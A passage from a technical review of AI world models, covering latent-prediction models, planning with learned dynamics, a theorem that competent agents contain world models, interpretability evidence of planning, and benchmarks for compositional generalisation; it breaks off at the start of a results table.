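where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. In the first term, every prediction starts from real frames. In the second, the model predicts frame 2 from frame 1 and then frame 3 from its own prediction, so training includes a little practice at rollouts. The loss leaves out rewards, goals and pixels. It also cannot restore anything that the frozen encoder discarded.

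Zhu points out that a model trained to predict its encoder's next representation can succeed trivially if the encoder maps every observation to the same constant. The next representation is then perfectly predictable but contains no information about the observation. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by taking its targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which training cannot directly adjust to make prediction easier.

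LeCun, who co-wrote *V-JEPA 2*, had earlier proposed stacking such models so that higher levels predict further ahead. His proposal was a blueprint without a training objective, according to *VJEPA* (2026). *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) supplies one. Each level encodes the representations of the level below, and one step at a level covers two steps of the level beneath it. Every level has its own prediction loss, plus a term that keeps its representations spread out so that they don't become constant.

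In a simulated maze with a four-legged "ant" robot, the higher levels keep the ant's position but discard the pose of its legs. The legs swing back and forth many times while the body moves a short way, so their pose soon becomes unpredictable, and the loss encourages each level to keep only what it can predict. The effect requires this difference in speed. In the object-handling tasks, which are closer to the block on the table, everything changes at similar rates and the higher levels discard little.

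### Predicting text

For an AI system that works with software, much of the environment is already text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) defines a text world model as one that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a written description of the next state. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two language models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven settings, including terminals, websites and Android phones. In one example, the action is running a Python script, and the model predicts the resulting out-of-memory error. In another, the action is tapping "Buy Now", and the model writes the code for the checkout screen.

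*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) gives the usual loss as the negative log-probability of the recorded response, $-\log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$, which is small when the model assigns that response a high probability. But the response may not show what changed. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can alter the computer without printing anything. A model could correctly predict the empty output, yet still predict the file's contents when a later command tries to read it. A full description of the state may also be too long for a prompt, according to *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026), so the model may not receive the facts that determine the outcome.

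A web page can contain thousands of tokens, but a click changes only a few, so some models predict only the change. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which short descriptions of the change worked about as well as full pages for choosing the next few actions, but got worse fastest as the plans grew longer. In another approach, a language model writes a program that computes the next state. Some models of the physical world divide the work similarly. Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) describes Fysiverse, released in July 2026, in which a physics engine calculates what happens and a generative model draws it.

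### Searching with a learned model

MuZero chooses its moves with nearly the same tree search as AlphaZero, but the positions in the tree are internal states. MuZero's search has to predict that a line of play ends badly, where AlphaZero's can use the rules to recognise checkmate. Looking further ahead therefore corrects an error in MuZero's search only if the model predicts the later positions correctly.

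In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it matched the performance of a search that used the exact rules. In Atari games, extra search helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. The researchers suggest that the model may be less accurate in Atari than in Go.

### Model-predictive control

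Tree search suits a short list of possible moves, but a robot's push can have any strength. The planner can instead try out whole sequences of actions, keep the ones that come closest to the goal, and look for better ones nearby. The *cross-entropy method* does this with random sampling. Take the block at 20 cm, sliding 4 cm per unit, and let the planner look for two pushes that bring it to 40 cm:

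1. For each push, start with a bell curve of possible strengths, here with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Draw several candidate sequences at random. Four draws might be (1.0, 2.0), (3.2, 2.4), (2.4, 2.0) and (3.0, 3.4).
3. Run each candidate through the world model. The predicted final positions are 32, 42.4, 37.6 and 45.6 cm.
4. Keep the best candidates. The second and third each miss by 2.4 cm, and the others miss by 8 and 5.6.
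5. Fit new bell curves to the candidates kept. The means become 2.8 and 2.2, and the standard deviations shrink to 0.4 and 0.2.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the means. Here they already give a predicted final position of 40 cm.

*Model-predictive control* carries out only the first action of such a plan, observes the result and plans again. Suppose the block actually slides 3.5 cm per unit. If the arm made both planned pushes, the block would stop at 37.5 cm, just short of the square. But after the first push, the camera shows the block at 29.8 cm instead of the predicted 31.2 cm. The planner then computes a final push of 2.55 units, and the block stops at 38.7 cm, inside the square, even though the model still overestimates how far the block slides.

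Assran and colleagues used this method with V-JEPA 2-AC. A person supplies an image of the desired result, and the planner looks for actions that minimise

$$\lVert \hat z_{t+H} - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1,$$

the distance between the representation predicted after $H$ actions and that of the goal image. With 800 candidates and 10 rounds, planning one action took 16 seconds. With a model that generates video, it took 4 minutes for a tenth as many candidates. In two laboratories that were absent from the training data, the V-JEPA 2 arm moved a cup to a new place in 80% of 20 trials and a box in 65%. The planner looked only one action ahead, however, so people also had to provide images of the intermediate stages, such as the arm holding the cup.

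Longer plans are harder to find partly because there are more possibilities to search. With ten possible strengths per push, there are a thousand sequences of three pushes and a million of six. H-JEPA reduces this problem by planning from the top down. The highest level plans a coarse route to the goal, and the first predicted state on that route becomes the goal for the level below. This repeats down to the lowest level, which outputs motor commands. Each level improves its plan by calculating how small changes in the actions would affect the predicted distance to its goal, rather than by random sampling.

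In the ant maze, using three levels raised success from 18% to 73% and reduced computation. Both the division into stages and the abstract representations contributed. When Zhang and colleagues kept planning at the lowest level but measured distance to the goal in the top level's representation, success was only 22%. A hierarchy whose levels all shared one representation succeeded little more than half as often as H-JEPA. But extra levels don't always help. The three-level model did badly on a task with short recordings, probably because too few were long enough to train it.

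Even efficient planning repeats the same kind of calculation before every action. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) replaces most of that calculation with a network that learns to propose good action sequences. The world model then only compares 32 proposals and picks the best.

### Training in imagination

A system can also plan in advance by practising inside the world model and storing what it learns in a policy. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom player learned this way. Dreamer 4 trains in three stages. It first learns to predict video, then gains a policy head, which imitates recorded players, and a reward head, which learns to recognise success at tasks such as mining iron. In the third stage, the model starts from a recorded moment, the policy chooses an action, the model predicts what follows, and the cycle repeats. The reward head scores each rollout, and a value head estimates the rewards that would come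 after it ends. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores and estimates to improve the policy.

The practice is useful only if the simulation is not biased towards success. A model that received "find a diamond" as an input could learn to predict diamonds, since recordings of that task often contain them. Hafner and colleagues therefore designed the network so that its predictions of the world can use the actions but not the task. They also trained those predictions on an even sample of the recordings, without the extra successful ones they used to train the policy.

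After this training, Dreamer 4 played 1,000 one-hour games in real Minecraft, where it had never practised. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them, compared with 11% for a large vision-language model trained to imitate the same recordings. It found diamonds in 0.7%. Practising in imagination also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, especially on the harder steps.

In the test, the researchers guided Dreamer 4 through a fixed sequence of smaller tasks, so it did not work out the whole route to a diamond by itself. An experienced player needs about 24,000 actions to get one. Dreamer 4's discount factor is 0.997 per action, so a reward 1,000 actions away, or 50 seconds of play, counts for only 5% of its value.

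### How simulation produces behaviour that the data lack

A policy that imitates recordings learns what people did given what they were trying to do, while a dynamics function learns what happened after each action, regardless of the goal. Suppose the robot's recordings contain only random pushes, and none of them moves a block onto the marked square, so there is no success to imitate. The recordings still show how blocks slide, so a planner can combine pushes in an order that nobody tried and predict that they will move a block onto the square. If the square moves, the planner can use the same dynamics function and change only how it scores the predicted outcomes.

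How easily a user can set a new goal depends on what the model predicts:

| Model | What it learns to predict | How to set a new goal |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Rewards, values and the search's choices | Train it again with the new reward |
| Dreamer 4 | Video, plus rewards for a list of tasks | Train the reward head on labelled examples |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Representations of video frames | Provide an image of the goal |
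| Text world models | The next observation in words or code | Describe the goal and have a language model judge the outcomes |

For this to work, the model's predictions must hold even for actions the recorded operators would not have chosen. Suppose the operators always pushed gently near the edge of the table, so no block ever fell. One model could learn that gentle pushes are safe there, and another that blocks near the edge never fall. Both fit the recordings perfectly, but they predict different outcomes for a hard push.

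The internal state also has to keep the information the new goal depends on. MuZero's internal state, for example, need not keep information about the blue square. The score has to rank outcomes by how well they meet the goal. If the ant's goal is to reach a place in the maze, a distance measure that includes leg pose may favour a plan that ends in the wrong corridor with the legs in the right position.

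Designers often limit how far a plan can depart from the recordings. Assran and colleagues limited the arm to about 13 cm of movement per action, because larger movements were rare in the training data. Dreamer 4 penalises its policy for drifting from the imitation policy, and *WARP-JEPA* trains its proposals to stay close to demonstrated behaviour. These limits make the system less likely to act on a false prediction, but they also rule out some new behaviour that would have worked.

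## World models inside systems that were not built with one

MuZero, Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2-AC each have a part that predicts the results of actions, but many capable systems do not. Developers train a *model-free* agent only to choose good actions, and they train a language model to predict text. Either system may still acquire an *implicit world model*, meaning knowledge of how its environment works that nobody designed its network to hold. An agent with such knowledge could in principle work out how to reach a goal it never trained on.

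### A theorem about competent agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves that one can calculate how an environment behaves from the policy of any agent able to reach a wide range of multi-step goals in it. The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and that its policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

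A simple goal is to bring about a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is a series of simple goals to be achieved in a fixed order, and its *depth* $n$ is the number of simple goals it contains. A composite goal consists of several sequential goals and is met by achieving any one of them. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

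The agent does not have to be perfect. Its *failure rate* $\delta$ limits how far its chance of success may fall below that of the best possible policy:

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \ge (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi').$$

If $\delta = 0.1$ and the best policy would reach a goal 80% of the time, the agent must reach it at least 72% of the time. If this holds for every composite goal of depth up to $n$, the policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

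$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

### Reading probabilities off choices

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent bets. Suppose a certain push moves the block onto the marked square with probability 0.3, and the experimenter wants to discover this number from the robot's behaviour alone. The experimenter sets a goal with two ways to succeed. The robot first moves its arm left or right, then makes the push 25 times, resetting the block in between. If it moved left, it succeeds if the block lands on the square at most $k$ times. If it moved right, it succeeds if the block lands there more than $k$ times. The robot cannot influence how the pushes turn out, so its only real decision is the first movement, which commits it to one of the two bets.

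For $k = 6$, the chance of at most six successes is 0.34 and the chance of more than six is 0.66. For $k = 7$, the chances are 0.51 and 0.49. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than $k$" up to $k = 6$ and switches at $k = 7$, which gives an estimate of 7/25, or 0.28. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 might not switch until $k = 8$, which would give 0.32, because the two bets are almost equally good at $k = 7$. At $k = 6$ and $k = 8$, the two chances are too far apart for it to choose wrongly.

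In general, the number of successes in $m$ tries follows a binomial distribution, whose median is close to $mP$. A standard inequality limits the distance between the switching point and $mP$ to $\sqrt{mP(1-P)/(1-\delta)}$. Dividing this limit by $m$ bounds the error in the estimate of $P$. Each try adds two links to the chain (making the push and getting the outcome) and the first movement adds one, so the depth is $n = 2m + 1$. Substituting $m = (n-1)/2$ gives the bound in the theorem.

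The method needs no access to the network's weights. It uses a small family of goals for each transition, so the network only has to be competent at those goals.

With $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 51$, which corresponds to 25 tries, the error is at most about 0.105 for $P = 0.5$. For $P = 0.01$ it is at most about 0.021, about twice the probability. So the theorem does not guarantee that the agent distinguishes an accident that happens once in a hundred pushes from one that never happens. Lowering the bound to 0.001 for $P = 0.01$ would require the agent to be equally competent at goals of depth 22,000.

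### Goals that end after one step

The theorem needs goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent is optimal for every goal it must reach immediately after its first action, its policy cannot be used to bound any transition probability.

For immediate goals, the agent only has to know which action is best for each desired outcome. If a hard push gives the robot its best chance of reaching the square, the robot will push hard whether that chance is 0.9 or 0.1. The proof uses an extreme case, an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with every possible value of $P$. Longer goals reveal more because the agent has to compare different numbers of successes.

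### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof does not cover policies that choose at random or agents that see only part of the state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to both. For a random policy the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that flips a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its behaviour reveals nothing about which bet is better. Below that limit, the error after $m$ tries is at most

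$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

With 25 tries, $\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 0.5$, this is about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for a deterministic policy.

The same bound holds when the agent cannot see the full state, even if every state looks identical to it. The agent doesn't need to know where it is to win these bets. If it moves at random for long enough, it will eventually make the required number of tries, and again only the first decision needs knowledge. The result depends on stating goals in terms of the true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals instead concern only what the agent observes, and everything looks the same, the agent can be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also break the result,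 since wandering at random would no longer be a good strategy.

The extension also shows that much simpler bets are enough. An experimenter can offer the agent a choice between landing the block on the square once and missing it several times in a row. If $P = 0.3$, a perfect agent prefers three misses (a chance of 0.343) to one success, but one success to four misses (0.240). From these two choices, the experimenter can work out that $P$ is between 0.276 and 0.318.

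### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee applies only to agents that are competent across the whole range of goals, and real competence is usually uneven. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that if an imperfect deterministic policy depends only on the current state and the goal, its failure rate does not stay below any fixed level short of 1 as goals get deeper. For example, if an agent's chance of success is 1% worse than the best policy's at each link in the chain, its failure rate is about 0.4 at depth 51 and about 0.99 at depth 451.

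They instead offer a guarantee for individual transitions, covering only those that the agent handles well. For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 51$, their bound is about 0.043. However, someone must already know the true probability, or have a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions qualify. They tested agents that planned with incomplete knowledge of a 625-position maze. The agents reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were at qualifying positions, but often got stuck in loops when they were elsewhere.

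The theorem also covers new goals only within one environment, and a wet table with different transition probabilities would be a different environment. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with changed environments. If wet tables are also shiny, an agent can plan well by knowing how often the two occur together. It needs to know which one causes the other only when someone polishes a dry table.

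Finally, a policy can contain information that the agent never uses to make predictions. An engineer who knows all the transition probabilities could work out the best action for every goal and history and store the answers in a table. An agent that looked up its actions there would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and the betting method would recover the probabilities from its choices, but the agent would not simulate anything. The theorem therefore does not establish that an agent plans with the information in its policy.

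The experiments in the same paper tested how well the method extracts a world model from agents that planned with an explicit learned one, so they also don't show whether a model-free agent would acquire one. Richens and colleagues built agents for a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and recovered its transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of up to depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents with 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

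### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it uses such knowledge. Early work mostly looked for a record of the current state. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves from the board game Othello and recovered the position of the pieces from its *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it runs. A record of the board falls short of a world model in the narrow sense, because it does not include the effect of the next move. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence that a chess-playing network looks ahead.

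Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, went further with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Each of the three layers in the agent's network holds 32 numbers for every square of the grid and updates them three times before each move.

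The researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a weighted sum of the network's activations. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". These probes did far better than similar probes given the puzzle itself instead of the activations, so most of the computation needed to predict these events took place in the network.

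The predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked, or reassigned a box to another target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave its network 15 extra updates, the decoded plan predicted the agent's later actions more accurately.

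They then changed the agent's plans, using puzzles they designed to have a short solution, which the agent normally chooses, and a similar but longer one. To steer it towards the longer solution, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its pattern for a direction to the activations for the first square of the long route. As a check, they repeated the procedure with random patterns of similar size.

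| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route: probe patterns | Random patterns | Agent pushes the box the long way: probe patterns | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely, but the probe patterns did better in every comparison. This is direct evidence, which the theorem cannot provide, that the agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates alternatives is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples of the agent revising a route. The probes decode only what the agent is going to do and where the boxes will go as a result. They do not show that the network could predict the effects of arbitrary actions, as a dynamics function is supposed to.

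The agent also formed sensible plans in some puzzles unlike those it trained on, including ones with extra boxes or with walls that appeared partway through. However, this network suits Sokoban unusually well because its layers have the same grid layout as the puzzle. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether model-free agents generally learn to plan.

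### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A network may represent something without relying on it when it learns a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, called an *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some generalisations over others when the data allow several.

In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers assigned each board a label of 0 or 1 at random, trained the network further on a small set of labelled games, and recorded the labels it predicted for other games. They repeated this with many random labellings. A network that generalises according to the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and should often give different labels to games that reach different ones. Writing $\hat m(x)$ for the label predicted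 for game $x$, the test measures

$$P\big[\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \text{same board}\big] \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - P\big[\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \text{different boards}\big].$$

They used a version of this test on planetary motion. They first trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (an $R^2$ of 1 means the predictions account for all the variation in the data). Under Newton's laws, the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next. But when the researchers trained the network further on 100 small tasks based on those quantities, it often treated very different situations alike and very similar ones differently.

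They also trained it to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. For our solar system, the researchers supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. In five separate samples the program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not involve distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

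That comparison somewhat favours the second model. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so a network given only positions has little chance of inferring that mass. But this can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas leave out distance, which is easy to calculate from positions.

The Othello results support the same conclusion. About 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training before the labelled games scored 0.71 and 0.84. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The networks tended to group boards by the next moves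 they allowed, the only distinction their original training required.

### How both kinds of evidence can hold

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network had not learned about forces. They found that it had not even learned a good map of space. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so at the start of training neighbouring positions had no more in common than distant ones. They trained new transformers on numerical coordinates and added noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network received.

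With only two past positions, a network needs something equivalent to the force. In their simulated orbits, where the sun's gravity always has the same strength, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{\vec r_t}{\lVert \vec r_t \rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

A planet in a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one time step $\Delta t$ of 0.2. Without gravity, it would then continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity, the last term, pulls it 0.04 towards the sun to (0.980, 0.199), which is back on the circle.

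Planets move in ellipses, as Kepler found, so with 100 past positions the network can also predict by fitting an ellipse to them and continuing the curve, without calculating a force.

Linear probes suggested that networks given two positions had learned to compute the force, while those given 100 had learned to fit an ellipse. With two positions, the probes recovered the force from the activations with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, but the dimensions of the ellipse with only about 0.9. With 100 positions, the values were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The ellipse-fitting networks also predicted further ahead more accurately, so ordinary training does not push a network with a long history to switch to forces. Like the Othello probes, these show what a network represents but not how it would generalise on a new task.

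Both methods work for ordinary orbits, but they should give different predictions if a spacecraft briefly fires its engine and then coasts. Its positions before and after the burn belong to different ellipses, so a network that fits one ellipse to all of them will predict the wrong path. The force-based rule needs only two positions from after the burn. Liu and colleagues expect force-based networks to do better outside the training data for similar reasons, but they didn't test this.

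The theorem and the orbit experiment are compatible because the theorem concerns agents that choose actions to reach many different goals, whereas the orbit network chose no actions and learned a single prediction task for which ellipses were enough. The Sokoban agent did have to choose its pushes, and a player who ignores where a box will end up soon gets stuck.

A general-purpose language model probably contains both world models and shortcuts. Its developers train it to predict text, which it can often do with shortcuts, and to complete tasks that may take many steps. Its implicit world model is likely to be most accurate where success in those tasks depended on predicting consequences. Elsewhere it may have learned only shortcuts, and its accuracy on familiar cases would not reveal the difference.

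## When familiar parts can be recombined

A heavy block on a wet table is a new combination for a robot that has encountered heavy blocks and wet tables only separately. General-purpose systems run into new combinations all the time, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than anyone can collect data. A world model's accuracy on new combinations depends largely on how the parts affect one another.

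### Seen combinations and possible ones

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, split the state of an environment into *factors* $z_1, \ldots, z_K$, such as the position of a block and the height of a gripper. Let $\mathcal Z_k$ be the set of values that factor $k$ takes anywhere in the training data, and $\mathcal A$ the set of actions that occur there. The *seen set* $\mathcal C^{\text{tr}}$ contains every full combination $(z_1, \ldots, z_K, a)$ in the training data. The *product set*

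$$\mathcal C^{\times} = \mathcal Z_1 \times \cdots \times \mathcal Z_K \times \mathcal A$$

contains every combination that one can build from the same values. A novel combination belongs to the product set but not to the seen set.

Training compares a model's predictions with the truth only on the seen set, so two models can agree perfectly there and disagree everywhere else. In the earlier sliding-block example, one model multiplied the effects of weight and water and the other added them, so their predictions differed only for the heavy block on the wet table. A model's prediction for a novel combination therefore comes from its inductive bias.

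### When a few recordings are enough

Nam and colleagues give a condition under which a model is sure to predict novel combinations well. Suppose that the next value of each factor depends on only a few of the current factors and actions, its *local inputs* $u_k$:

$$z_{k,t+1} = T_{k,r}(u_{k,t}).$$

The rule $T_{k,r}$ is a *local mechanism*. It depends on the regime $r$, such as free movement, contact or grasping, because a gripper command has different effects when the gripper is empty and when it holds a block. The model must identify the regime and must have learned each mechanism correctly on the local inputs in its training data. The new situation must also contain only local inputs that the data covered in that regime. The combination can then be new even though each mechanism receives only inputs covered in training.

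If $\epsilon_k$ is the largest error of the model's mechanism for factor $k$ on its training inputs, the error of one predicted step is at most

$$\sqrt{\epsilon_1^2 + \cdots + \epsilon_K^2}.$$

With three factors and errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 cm, the prediction is off by at most 0.3 cm, even for a combination that never occurred in training. (Errors can still build up over many steps.)

Three factors with ten values each and five actions make $10 \times 10 \times 10 \times 5 = 5{,}000$ combinations. If each factor depends only on itself and the action, each mechanism has $10 \times 5 = 50$ local inputs, for a total of 150. Fifty well-chosen recordings could cover all 150, since every recording contains one local input for each factor. One per cent of the product set would then be enough to fix the predictions for the rest.

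If one factor also depends on a second, as a block's next position depends on where the gripper is, the first factor's mechanism has $10 \times 10 \times 5 = 500$ local inputs, so covering them takes at least 500 recordings. A mechanism that depends on all three factors needs the full 5,000. Contact increases the number of recordings needed because when two objects touch, the movement of each depends on the other.

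The heavy block on the wet table does not meet the condition, because the force depends on weight and surface together and that pair is new. A model that has learned the right formula can still predict the force correctly, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The condition is also hard to meet. Nam and colleagues assume that training finds the correct mechanisms, and they do not claim that recordings of an expert are enough for this. A network usually receives all the factors at once, with no indication of which ones matter.

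### Word puzzles and invented languages

Researchers first studied the problem systematically in language. In 2018, Lake and Baroni published SCAN, a set of commands such as "walk twice" that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. In one test, the training data contain "jump" only as a command by itself, and the network then has to carry out "jump twice". According to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), networks with high training accuracy failed catastrophically on such recombinations. In CFQ, a later benchmark, the network has to translate questions into database queries. Its designers chose test questions that combine familiar parts in ways as different as possible from the training data, while keeping the parts themselves as familiar as possible.

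A good score on these tests can be misleading. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports the criticism that simple models can do well on SCAN without composing anything in an interesting way. It also points out that benchmarks meant to measure compositional generalisation rank the same models differently.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported that an ordinary network could generalise systematically after practising on many small invented languages. Each language has its own words and rules, which the network has to work out from 14 examples. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026), Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues trained such a network again, and it answered 95.2% of new questions correctly. But they found that 178 of the 200 test languages used a set of three rule types that had already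 occurred together in training, and only one contained a new rule type, so most questions put new words into familiar structures.

The network did much worse when the structure changed. Its accuracy was 0% when Willkomm and colleagues gave it rules that return one of their inputs, which are simpler than the rules it had practised but of a type that training did not include. It could also answer both parts of a chain of two rules correctly and still fail when it had to apply one rule to the output of the other. Even within the range of lengths used in training, accuracy fell from 98.4% for inputs of two words to 64.5% for inputs of eight. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) treats new combinations of features separately from the composition of functions, and this network illustrates why, since it learned to swap in new words without becoming good at chaining rules.

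### Video models and physical laws

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about physics. They trained video models on simulated scenes in which a red ball and four other objects fall and collide. The four come from eight types, which gives 70 combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing and trained on up to 60 others. People then judged whether the generated videos looked physically plausible.

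| Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The numbers for familiar combinations barely change, so they give no hint of how differently the three models handle new ones.

Two thirds of the new videos were implausible, even though the six training combinations already included every pair of object types. The training data probably still lacked many of the local inputs needed to satisfy the coverage condition, because two objects can meet at many angles and speeds, and three can collide at once. Kang and colleagues credit the later improvement to the greater variety of combinations, but their larger training sets also contained more videos, with 100,000 for each combination.

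A much simpler experiment isolates one cause of failure. The training videos showed only red balls and blue squares, all moving at constant speed. In all 1,400 tests, which began with a blue ball or a red square, the model turned blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls. An object's next shape actually depends only on its present shape, but colour predicted shape equally well in training, and the model relied on colour.

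The models could combine movements when the objects did not affect each other. In some training videos a blue square moved while a red ball stood still, and in others the ball bounced off a wall while the square stood still. The model then correctly predicted a scene in which both moved. It did badly with sizes and speeds outside the training range, which are new values rather than new combinations. For a ball moving in a straight line, the largest model compared had a speed error of 0.427 outside the range and 0.012 inside it, and more data did not reliably narrow the gap.

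*Apple-π* (2026) tests newer video models on chains of physical laws, such as those governing a ball that rolls down a slope and then flies off the end. The best video model scored 0.473 out of 1 across the whole benchmark, which also tests whether models can read labelled quantities and choose the right formula. Wan2.2 scored 0.20 on chained laws and averaged 0.29 across three categories of single laws. A related model, VBVR-Wan2.2, scored almost the same on both, with 0.387 on chained laws and 0.394 on single ones. Chaining laws can make the task harder, but these models also struggle with single laws.

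### The same physics with a different goal

Nam and colleagues' benchmark, released in October 2026, tests whether a world model can support planning for a goal different from the one pursued in its training data. Each model learns from recordings of one task. A planner then uses the model on a variant of that task with the same objects and physics.

In the training task Push-T, for example, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. In the variant Avoid-T, it has to reach a corner without touching the block. The success rate of one model, LeWorldModel, fell from 84.7% on Push-T to 27.3% on Avoid-T, even though Avoid-T sounds easier because the agent only has to move itself.

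The study uses four training tasks and eight variants. The researchers checked statistically that each factor and each action in a variant stayed within the values common in training. They also estimated how much the full combinations overlapped with the training data.

| Task | What the system has to do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Go through a gap to a target in the next room | Training |
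| TR-Route | Follow a bent route through a waypoint | Free movement |
| Push-T | Push a T-shaped block into a marked position | Training |
| Avoid-T | Reach a corner without touching the block | Free movement |
| Stack-T | Lay the block across the marked T, facing the other way | Contact |
| Push-T Antigoal | Push the block away from the mark and into a corner region | Contact |
| Insert-Peg | Put a peg into a slot | Training |
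| Avoid-Peg | Move the arm around the slot without touching the peg | Free movement |
| Extract-Peg | Pull the peg out and carry it elsewhere | Contact |
| Cube | Pick up a cube and place it | Training |
| Cube-Hop | Move and turn the gripper without moving the cube | Free movement |
| Cube-Diagonal | Grip the cube by opposite edges | Contact |

Five of the models work from images. LeWorldModel learns to encode images and to predict the next encoding, like the JEPA models described earlier. Sensorimotor World Model has the same basic design but must also infer which action led from one encoding to the next. DINO-WM predicts encodings produced by a large, frozen image encoder. The other two generate images. DriftWorld produces them in a single pass, and IRASim removes noise step by step from compressed video.

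Three more models receive the true state, such as the objects' exact positions and angles, so errors in processing images cannot affect them. Two are transformers that differ in how they take in the action, and the third is a small generative model based on DriftWorld.

All the models used the same planner, based on the cross-entropy method. It compared 300 candidate action sequences in each of 30 rounds. It then carried out all 25 steps of its plan before observing the result, and it had time for at most two plans, so it had little chance to correct a bad prediction. The next table gives success rates in per cent and uses the first of the two transformers to represent the true-state models.

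| Task | LeWorld-Model | Sensori-motor | DINO-WM | Drift-World | IRASim | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
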